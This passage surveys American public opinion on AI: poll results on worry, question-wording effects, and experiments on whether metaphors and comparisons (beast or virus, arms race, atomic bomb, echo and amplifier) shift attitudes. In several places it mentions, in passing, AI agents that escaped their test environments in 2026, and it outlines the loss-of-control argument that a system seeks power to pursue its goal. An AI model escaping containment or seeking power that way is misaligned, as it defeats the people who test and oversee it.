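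Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show causes. Participants gave their metaphor before reporting their trust, so some who had just typed "thief" may have reported less trust than they would have otherwise. The researchers also surveyed new participants each month, so they could not tell whether a given person's metaphor changed before their trust did. Over the same months, companies released new chatbots that people could talk to more naturally, and participants may simply have been describing the products they used.

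Studies of newspapers are even weaker evidence on whether metaphors change attitudes, because they involve no readers. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly over several years to see whether their metaphors or their attitudes change first. Even then, news of a serious accident might change someone's metaphor one month and their trust in AI the next, without either affecting the other. Assigning comparisons at random avoids this problem, because the news then doesn't influence which comparison each person hears.

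## Surveys: how worried people are about AI, and about what

Most Americans are worried about AI. Pollsters seldom mention the gold rush, the atomic bomb or *Star Trek*, but their results show how worried people are, what worries them and when the worry grew. Any claim that comparisons have made people more anxious must be consistent with those results.

### The latest levels

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, to find out how much answers about AI depend on the question. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

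All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Strong views were also mostly negative in an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

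People are also uneasy about the pace of development. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% thought too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The most alarming figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of respondents said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all.

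Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. But in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

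### How the question changes the answer

Some pollsters offer a middle answer, while others make people choose a side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, offers a middle answer.

| Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More concerned or more excited?** (McClain and Park) | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| **Good or bad for the United States over ten years?** (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 39% | 35% | 18% |
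| **More harm or more good in your daily life?** (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

Quinnipiac's negative figure is almost the same as Pew's, but its positive figure is nearly four times as high. Many people who give a middle answer may therefore lean positive when they have to choose. But the questions also differ in other ways, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it.

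Offering "not sure" as an answer has a similar effect. Hardly anybody was undecided in a Fox News poll in January, in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly and 33% thought the pace was right, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later, Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Only 19% thought the pace was right, but 63% still thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Some people who approve of the current pace in other polls may have no opinion.

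Answers vary most on questions about extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports 41% when the question said "a technology" instead of AI. Quinnipiac's figure was 73%, probably partly because its wording, "could potentially threaten", covers much milder outcomes. The timing may also have raised the figure, since Quinnipiac asked after the news that AI agents had escaped their test environments.

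Being concerned about a danger is also different from expecting it, so the 73% is not the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Which worries resemble which comparison

The worries can be grouped by the comparison they resemble, though this grouping is an interpretation and no pollster used it. A worry that resembles a comparison need not have come from it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, didn't need the gold rush comparison to fear for his job. He told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

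**Lost jobs and concentrated wealth** are the worries that best fit the gold rush comparison. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. When Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025. Fewer people fear for their own work. In the spring, 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are among those who stand to gain most.

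Opposition to data centres also fits the gold rush comparison, though less obviously. Like the farmers below the hydraulic mines, people who live near a data centre may suffer problems such as noise while others profit. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so the rise reflects people changing their minds rather than a change in who was surveyed.

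**Catastrophe and war** are the fears closest to the atomic bomb. They include the concern about human survival that 73% reported, but most people's fears are about people using a dangerous tool. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The bomb comparison therefore fits the public's main fear better than it fits the loss of control that many safety researchers fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry about AI acting alone.

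Worries about **dependence and unreality** are the closest to the holodeck comparison. In the Annenberg surveys, 48% expected AI to harm mental health and 17% expected it to help, while 51% expected it to harm the accuracy of online news and 12% expected it to help. People were less negative about their own experience. In Pew's February survey, 7% of adults thought chatbots hurt their relationships, 6% thought they helped, and only 4% used them for companionship. Either the harm falls on a few people, or most people are worried about others.

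People's greatest worries about AI don't match any of the three comparisons. Of the 13 areas in the Annenberg surveys, people were most negative about privacy, where 69% expected AI to do harm and 6% expected it to help. Children's safety online came next, with 61% expecting harm and 11% expecting help. The most vivid image in a debate isn't necessarily what worries most people, as with grey goo in the debate over nanotechnology. The comparisons also have little to do with people's greatest hope, medical research, which 57% expected AI to improve.

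### How AI ranks against nuclear weapons

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about 15 global risks, including AI and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent rated how likely some of these risks were and how large their impact would be, with 4 meaning a catastrophic impact. On average, respondents put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45% and their impact at 2.29, according to *Appendix C* of the report. For weapons of mass destruction, the averages were 49% and 3.04.

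The two likelihoods are close, so the difference lay mostly in how bad people thought the outcome would be. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest impact of all 15 risks, and AI had the second lowest, just above a failure to address climate change. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rough measure of expected harm:

*AI:* 0.45 × 2.29 ≈ 1.03

*weapons of mass destruction:* 0.49 × 3.04 ≈ 1.49

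By this measure, people in 2018 considered weapons of mass destruction about 45% worse than AI. Comparing AI to the atomic bomb would then have suggested a much greater danger than most of them had in mind.

The newest similar ranking is from August 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI came fifth with 16%, including 21% of people under 30 and 11% of those over 64.

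These results do not show whether worry about AI has grown relative to worry about nuclear weapons since 2018, because the question formats differed. People who rate each risk separately can call all of them serious, while people limited to three have to choose. YouGov also drew its sample from volunteers and asked before the AI incidents of 2026. The ranking does suggest that nuclear war still frightened people more than AI in 2025, which fits its place among dread risks. Comparing AI to the bomb therefore links it to something people fear more. Randomised tests are needed to show whether the comparison makes listeners fear AI more or just strikes them as exaggerated.

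### When the worry grew

Pew's question is one of the few that pollsters have repeated for years. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| **18–29** | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| **30–49** | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| **50–64** | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
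| **65 and over** | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In that period, ChatGPT became famous and the heads of AI companies signed a warning that mentioned extinction and nuclear war in the same sentence. Either event could have raised concern, as could the heavy news coverage in general, so the timing doesn't prove that the nuclear comparison caused the increase.

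Overall concern hardly changed after 2023, even though this comparison kept circulating. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the comparison steadily makes people more anxious. Perhaps it had already reached most of the people it could frighten. It may also have alarmed some people while everyday use reassured others. Concern did change in opposite directions in different age groups, rising by 13 points among adults under 30 from 2023 to 2026 and falling by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A comparison that everybody hears can't easily explain both changes.

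Short-term changes need even more caution. In September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The poll's margin of error was three points either way, so chance alone could account for the rise, although Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) presents the 39% as a record.

### Other countries

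Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In Pew's 2025 surveys, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries and 16% in South Korea. American films and headlines about AI reach most of these countries, so differences this large probably have local causes, such as how people expect AI to affect their own economy.

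Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) describes a poll in which people in the G7 countries and in Brazil, India, China and South Africa rated 32 risks, including AI. Cyberattacks came first in the G7 and climate change in the other four countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference*. Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy* reports that AI and robots had risen twelve places in five years. Some of that rise may reflect falling concern about other risks, such as Russia, which dropped from second place to eighth in the G7.

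### Winning the race or keeping control

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 of them to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least 6, including 37% who gave it 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that the United States must win an AI race.

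People can want their country to stay ahead in AI and still think safety matters more. When the Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. AP-NORC found the same order of priorities without forcing a choice. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

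In RAND's data, people who knew more about AI placed more importance on US leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to seize an opportunity, a motive closer to that of a gold rush than an arms race.

From 30 July to 7 August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefed and surveyed 1,202 adults on proposals to regulate AI. Respondents read arguments for and against each proposal, judged how convincing they were and then made a decision. Experts from each side had checked that the arguments were the strongest available.

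Most people found the arguments both for and against regulating AI convincing, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between 59% and 69% accepted the arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people's lives, for instance that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% accepted the arguments in favour. In the end, 79% wanted such AI to pass a government test before anyone could use it.

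The same survey asked about a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. One objection it presented was a version of the arms race argument, that enemies might use the weapons anyway and gain the upper hand. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found each objection convincing, yet 74% supported the treaty. So at least 34% (60 + 74 − 100) found the arms race objection convincing but still supported the treaty.

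The Maryland survey had no comparison group that decided without reading the arguments, so it can't show how much the arguments changed people's minds. It also drew on volunteers, and only 7.9% of the people invited took part. But surveys with random samples had similar results. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

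### Is this an ordinary panic about new technology?

Some analysts think these fears will pass, as fears of earlier inventions did. Newspapers in the 19th century blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed jazz for tooth decay. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, by Grady and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a cycle with four stages. At first few people know the technology. Then campaigners, threatened industries and the press spread alarm. Fear subsides as the public begins to use the technology, and finally people move on to the next panic. The report advises governments not to pass laws aimed at generative AI until the panic is over.

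In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, James Lewis calls the existential threat from AI nonsense and lists earlier predictions of doom, such as mass famine, that did not come true. He traces the fear to nuclear war, the one technological danger he considers truly existential, which he thinks taught film-makers and their audiences to expect science to end in catastrophe. If he is right, the bomb was shaping how people think about AI long before anyone explicitly compared the two.

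Both arguments rely on selected cases. Industry also dismissed critics of asbestos and leaded petrol as alarmists, and those critics were right. Some of the chosen examples are also weaker than they look. Lewis counts a warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed seven million, but that figure includes only officially recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the true toll was already about 15 million by the end of 2021. Grady and Castro call musicians' fears of recorded sound unfounded because live music survived, but thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs when films acquired soundtracks.

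Their theory makes a testable prediction, that fear will fall as people get used to AI. Frequent users are less pessimistic than non-users, which seems to support it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of frequent users expected AI to be good for the country and 29% expected it to be bad. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected it to be good and 54% bad. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so these figures don't show that using AI makes people less worried.

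Trends over time are a better test, and so far they go against the theory. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026 (though Pew changed the question slightly), but concern did not fall. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet concern has grown most among those under 30 and has fallen among people aged 50 to 64. This age pattern is also the reverse of the one in the panics over novels, jazz and film, when older people worried about the young. Grady and Castro could answer that the peak is still to come, since the panic over novels lasted for decades, but then their theory offers little guidance about what to do now.

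AI also differs in who raises the alarm. In the cycle Grady and Castro describe, much of the fear comes from established industries that the invention threatens. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it, and by September 2026 even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, compares worries about radio in the 1940s with worries about social media. In the cycle it describes, a new technology spreads among young people and alarms their elders, and politicians ask scientists whether it does harm. The scientists start almost from scratch, making little use of research on the previous technology, and the public moves on to the next one before they have an answer. Orben does not conclude that the worries are baseless. In her account, the problem is that good evidence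 arrives too late to inform decisions, which is a reason to speed up research rather than wait for people to calm down.

"Panic" may overstate how worried people are. Only 30% of the people in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and a larger group wanted them to slow down. In the poll that Jain describes, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, although more than four times as many thought it would probably wipe out humanity.

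## Experiments on wording: whether a comparison changes opinions of AI

Surveys cannot show whether comparing AI to the atomic bomb frightens people or whether frightened people like the comparison. Experiments can, by randomly assigning what people read. For example, researchers could randomly assign 1,000 people to read either an article that compares AI to the atomic bomb or the same article without the comparison. The two groups would contain roughly the same proportions of optimists and programmers. If their answers then differed, the cause would be either the comparison or chance, and a difference of a given size is less likely to be due to chance when the groups are larger.

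The size of the difference matters as well. For yes-or-no answers, the effect size is simply a gap in percentage points. For answers on a scale, researchers usually divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary:

*effect size* = (*average of one group* − *average of the other*) / *standard deviation*

By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, the groups overlap so much that a typical member of the higher-scoring group scores above only 58% of the lower-scoring group. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. An experiment's power is its probability of detecting an effect that exists.

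### A beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. All the students saw the same crime figures, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and the rest that it was a virus infecting the city. When asked for remedies, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The other students in each group favoured social reforms such as better schools.

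Gentner's theory of analogy would predict this. In a separate survey, people who imagined a real beast loose in a city wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it, while people who imagined a real virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students seem to have adopted the remedy that went with the image.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky still found a gap, 71% to 54%, when the reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus". The gap disappeared when people gave a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report without the metaphor, so having a beast in mind was not enough. When participants chose one subject to investigate further, 40% of those who had read about a beast chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read about a virus. That difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. A metaphor may therefore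 work mainly by affecting how people interpret what they read next.

Hardly any of the students noticed the metaphor's influence. Only 3% named it as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

### The effect shrinks

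In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the test once in the Netherlands and three times in the United States. They added a neutral version, in which crime was described only as a "problem". They also wrote versions without the report's other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which could have reinforced the comparison to a beast or a virus. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the report.

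The choice of word made no difference in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement, whether the text called crime a beast, a virus or a problem.

The first three experiments found no effect, but they may have been too small to detect one. Each had about 250 people, which gave it a less than 30% chance of detecting a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people to raise that chance to 80%. Their fourth experiment had 1,026 people and also found no effect.

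In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) disputed the classification of one of the five possible answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had earlier rated these programmes at 59, but a new group in 2014 rated them at 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, they found an effect of about five points in the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues, and much the same in a new experiment of their own. Under the old classification, the combined data had shown the opposite effect, with virus readers keener on enforcement.

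The new ratings were a reason to reclassify the answer, but a result is fragile if it reverses when one answer changes category. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment that avoided this problem by offering only two answers, more street patrols or better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. The difference was statistically significant in their own test, which counted how many answers matched the metaphor. A direct comparison of the two percentages is less convincing, because with about 260 people per group, the margin of error on the 7.6-point gap is about 8.5 points either way.

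| Experiment | People who read about a beast or a virus | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several phrases** | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| **Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word** | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| **Steen and colleagues, 2014, fourth experiment, original classification** | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| **Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two answers** | 521 | 61% | 53% |

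The 2011 paper reported that a metaphor could divide people more than party loyalty did. But in the two-answer experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats preferred patrols. That 22-point gap was about three times as large as the gap between people who read the beast metaphor and people who read the virus metaphor.

A German test did not settle the dispute. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the expected effect among 115 students and graduates, but only after leaving out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they followed the original procedure in full, the difference was not significant.

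Research on other subjects also suggests that the effects are small. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites several reviews that combined earlier experiments and found that metaphors were, on average, slightly more persuasive than literal wording. The results varied widely, and some metaphors made a text less persuasive. A journalist who writes "AI arms race" instead of "AI competition" might therefore change few or no readers' opinions.

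### Describing AI as if it were human

Experiments on AI allow a more direct test. People most often compare AI to a person, and critics worry that human-like language leads readers to overestimate what AI can do. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited articles about AI into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

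Between January and May 2026, American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained, of whom 718 had read one of these four sets of articles.

The researchers measured 13 opinions, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether AI will replace doctors and whether people might lose control of it. They analysed the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For 12 of the 13 opinions, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that human-like language made no difference. It was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers. Small effects are still possible, and so are effects that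 build up over years of reading.

The other 97 participants read articles about severe dangers from AI, a set the researchers called "Doomsday". Their opinion of AI's effect on society worsened. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had changed as if it had not. The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

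One passage in the Doomsday articles warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The study can't isolate the effect of this comparison, because the passage came among pages of other warnings and no group read the same pages without it. Hou and colleagues also measured the Doomsday effect by comparing answers before and after reading, not by comparing randomly chosen groups. They asked the same question about society both times but different questions about safety testing, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the change in questions.

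### From one sentence to a whole article

The closest thing to a randomised test of a science fiction comparison dates from March 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed 1,936 Americans a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, some a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", and some both. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no picture or pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots or menacing AIs from films (a Terminator, the logo of its creator Skynet, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series).

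On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and people who read only the warning averaged 2.41, an effect size of 0.17. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence. Pictures of film villains had no clear effect by themselves, but pictures and sentences did have an effect in combination. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains next to the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw voice assistants next to the hopeful sentence. People may need a written message to know what to conclude from a picture of the Terminator. Because the fictional characters in the experiment were villains, it can't show how the holodeck or the replicator, which promise something people want, would affect opinions.

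Longer texts have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, policing and schools. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points and the benefit article raised them by 0.40. Support for federal regulation changed less, rising by 0.21 points after the risk article and not changing detectably after the benefit article.

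The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final groups had 829 people for benefits, 877 for risks and 1,330 for the control. If people who read for longer think differently about AI, some of the difference from the control group existed before anyone read an article, and nobody can correct for this precisely. The difference between the two article groups is more reliable because the same rule applied to both.

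*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on a narrower subject, AI's energy use, with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, and others read that its electricity use rivals that of countries. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read neither text. The scales for the two opinions in the table ran from −100 to 100.

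| | Control group's average | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI will be good for the environment** | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| **Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies** | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. This seems reasonable, since someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity may still distrust regulators, or may already have wanted regulation for other reasons. An experimenter who measures only beliefs will therefore overestimate how much a text changes support for policy.

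Support changed more for policies closely tied to the text. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the positive text, which was about saving energy in buildings. The negative text was only about energy, but it also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do for humanity by 10.5 points. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist supplied the information.

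Each of these texts contained facts and reasons. A comparison could have a similar effect if the writer spells out what follows from it, for example by explaining that rival states built thousands of nuclear weapons because each feared the other. But the history alone might persuade readers, so an experimenter would need to separate its effect from that of the comparison.

### Arguing about an arms race

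The survey of Americans that Zhang and Dafoe ran in 2018 included an experiment on the AI arms race, which they report in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everybody read that leading analysts believed an arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

- **National advantage.** A senior security official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
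- **Risk of war.** The article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

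Most of the articles had little effect. The exception was the risk-of-war article with the Musk quotation, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the report. That article did not significantly increase support for cooperation. The same warning with a Hawking quotation had no clear effect on either question.

One positive result out of six is weak evidence. If none of the three articles had any effect on either answer, and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be

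1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The Musk article may still have had an effect, and Zhang and Dafoe had a plausible explanation. Its readers were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives, whereas Americans in general saw little conflict between them. Across all participants, the correlation between answers about the two was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that everybody treated them as opposites. A warning about an arms race may change what people want only if they first hear that the race makes cooperation harder.

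The experiment can't show how the words "arms race" affect opinions, because every group read them. Testing this would require describing the same rivalry to some people as an arms race and to others as, for instance, commercial competition. The University of Maryland's 2025 survey doesn't show the effect either, because it had no comparison group.

### Echoes and amplifiers

Campaigners also test comparisons, usually to find one that helps their cause. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends two. The first is that AI "echoes" the biases in its data, so society's prejudices come back in its results. The second is that AI "amplifies" those biases, as an amplifier makes a sound louder, because a biased program can make decisions about far more people than a biased official can.

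The researchers chose these metaphors to counter several common ideas about AI. Many people regard AI as objective, so they blame any harm on those who misuse it. People also think of AI as a product that some can afford and others can't, or as a rival to humanity that runs without human help. None of these ideas helps people see why an honest police department that uses AI might send too many patrols to a Black neighbourhood. The word "echo" conveys the reason: police made more arrests there in the past, so the data show more crime there.

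The evidence for the metaphors is modest. In three rounds of experiments, FrameWorks Institute assigned 7,867 American adults to read one of many short texts or none. With the echo metaphor, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75%, which was not statistically significant. The increase was 6.50% when the text also explained that powerful people control AI. With the amplification metaphor, agreement that AI is unbiased fell by 3.99%, and agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by 3.57%, though this rise met only a looser standard of significance.

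These results don't isolate the effect of the metaphors, because the comparison group read nothing. A paragraph explaining that human biases get into AI might change a reader's mind even without the word "echo". The sentences about power seem to have changed opinions more than the metaphor did. The round with the echo texts also had only about 225 people per group, if the groups were equal (3,379 people across 14 texts and a control group), which is few for detecting effects this small.

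One of the 14 texts described AI as "mining" data and extracting value from it. This was the closest any of these experiments came to the gold rush comparison. FrameWorks does not include mining among the metaphors it recommends.

FrameWorks also advises campaigners to add that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, some participants began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. Hearing that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them, and they went on to discuss what people could do about AI. FrameWorks considers this a success because it wants the public to concentrate on present harms. However, six focus groups of six people are too few to establish how common this reaction would be.

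The reassurance is based on a mistake, because the argument for loss of control does not depend on AI being conscious. A chess program can trap a player's king without being aware of anything. Hinton's argument requires only that an AI system has a goal and can work out that more power would help achieve it. The AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 did so whether or not they were conscious. Some participants may have been afraid specifically of a machine that wakes up and resents people, and the statement addresses that fear, but it does not address the worry that a system will pursue the wrong goal.

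### Passing mentions and open arguments

Almost all these experiments measured opinions minutes after a single reading. Outside an experiment, people hear phrases like "AI race" in passing for years. With repetition, tiny effects might add up to a large one, or people might stop noticing the phrases.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide indirect evidence. They built a chatbot and assigned 3,160 American voters who already used it to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against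 their view.

The eight weeks of quiet argument changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation changed them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the quiet arguments grew over time.

The quiet arguments failed partly because many people never met them. Basic income did not come up at all for 40% of the group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on the other 60% was about

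0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The people who encountered the arguments did so in only a few conversations each, so the experiment tested occasional mentions more than constant repetition.

Comparisons of AI to a gold rush or a bomb differ from this in that they are about AI itself, newspapers don't tailor them to oppose each reader's views, and people who follow the news closely may see them every day. But the result is evidence against the assumption that any influence people don't notice must be powerful. It also fits the other experiments, in which changing a few words had little effect and a page of reasons had much more. If the same holds for comparisons, a speech that explains why AI is like the bomb should affect opinions more than a hundred headlines that only mention the comparison.

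A side experiment by Velez and colleagues also suggests how long such effects might last. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it favourably to some of them. This changed opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained.

### The missing test

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read that AI is like a gold rush, an atomic bomb or a holodeck. Researchers have tested warnings of extinction, but such warnings don't necessarily compare AI to anything. Testing the three comparisons would be simple but would require many participants.

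An experiment could give each participant one of four versions of an article about a new AI model. One version would open by comparing AI to the gold rush, another to the atomic bomb and a third to the holodeck, while the fourth would have no comparison. The comparison should come early, because the crime metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report. Participants would then say whether the government should have to approve powerful AI models before their release. The experiment would need enough people to detect a rise from, for example, 50% support in the control group to 55%.

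The number needed in each group depends on how much yes-or-no answers vary and on the size of the difference:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

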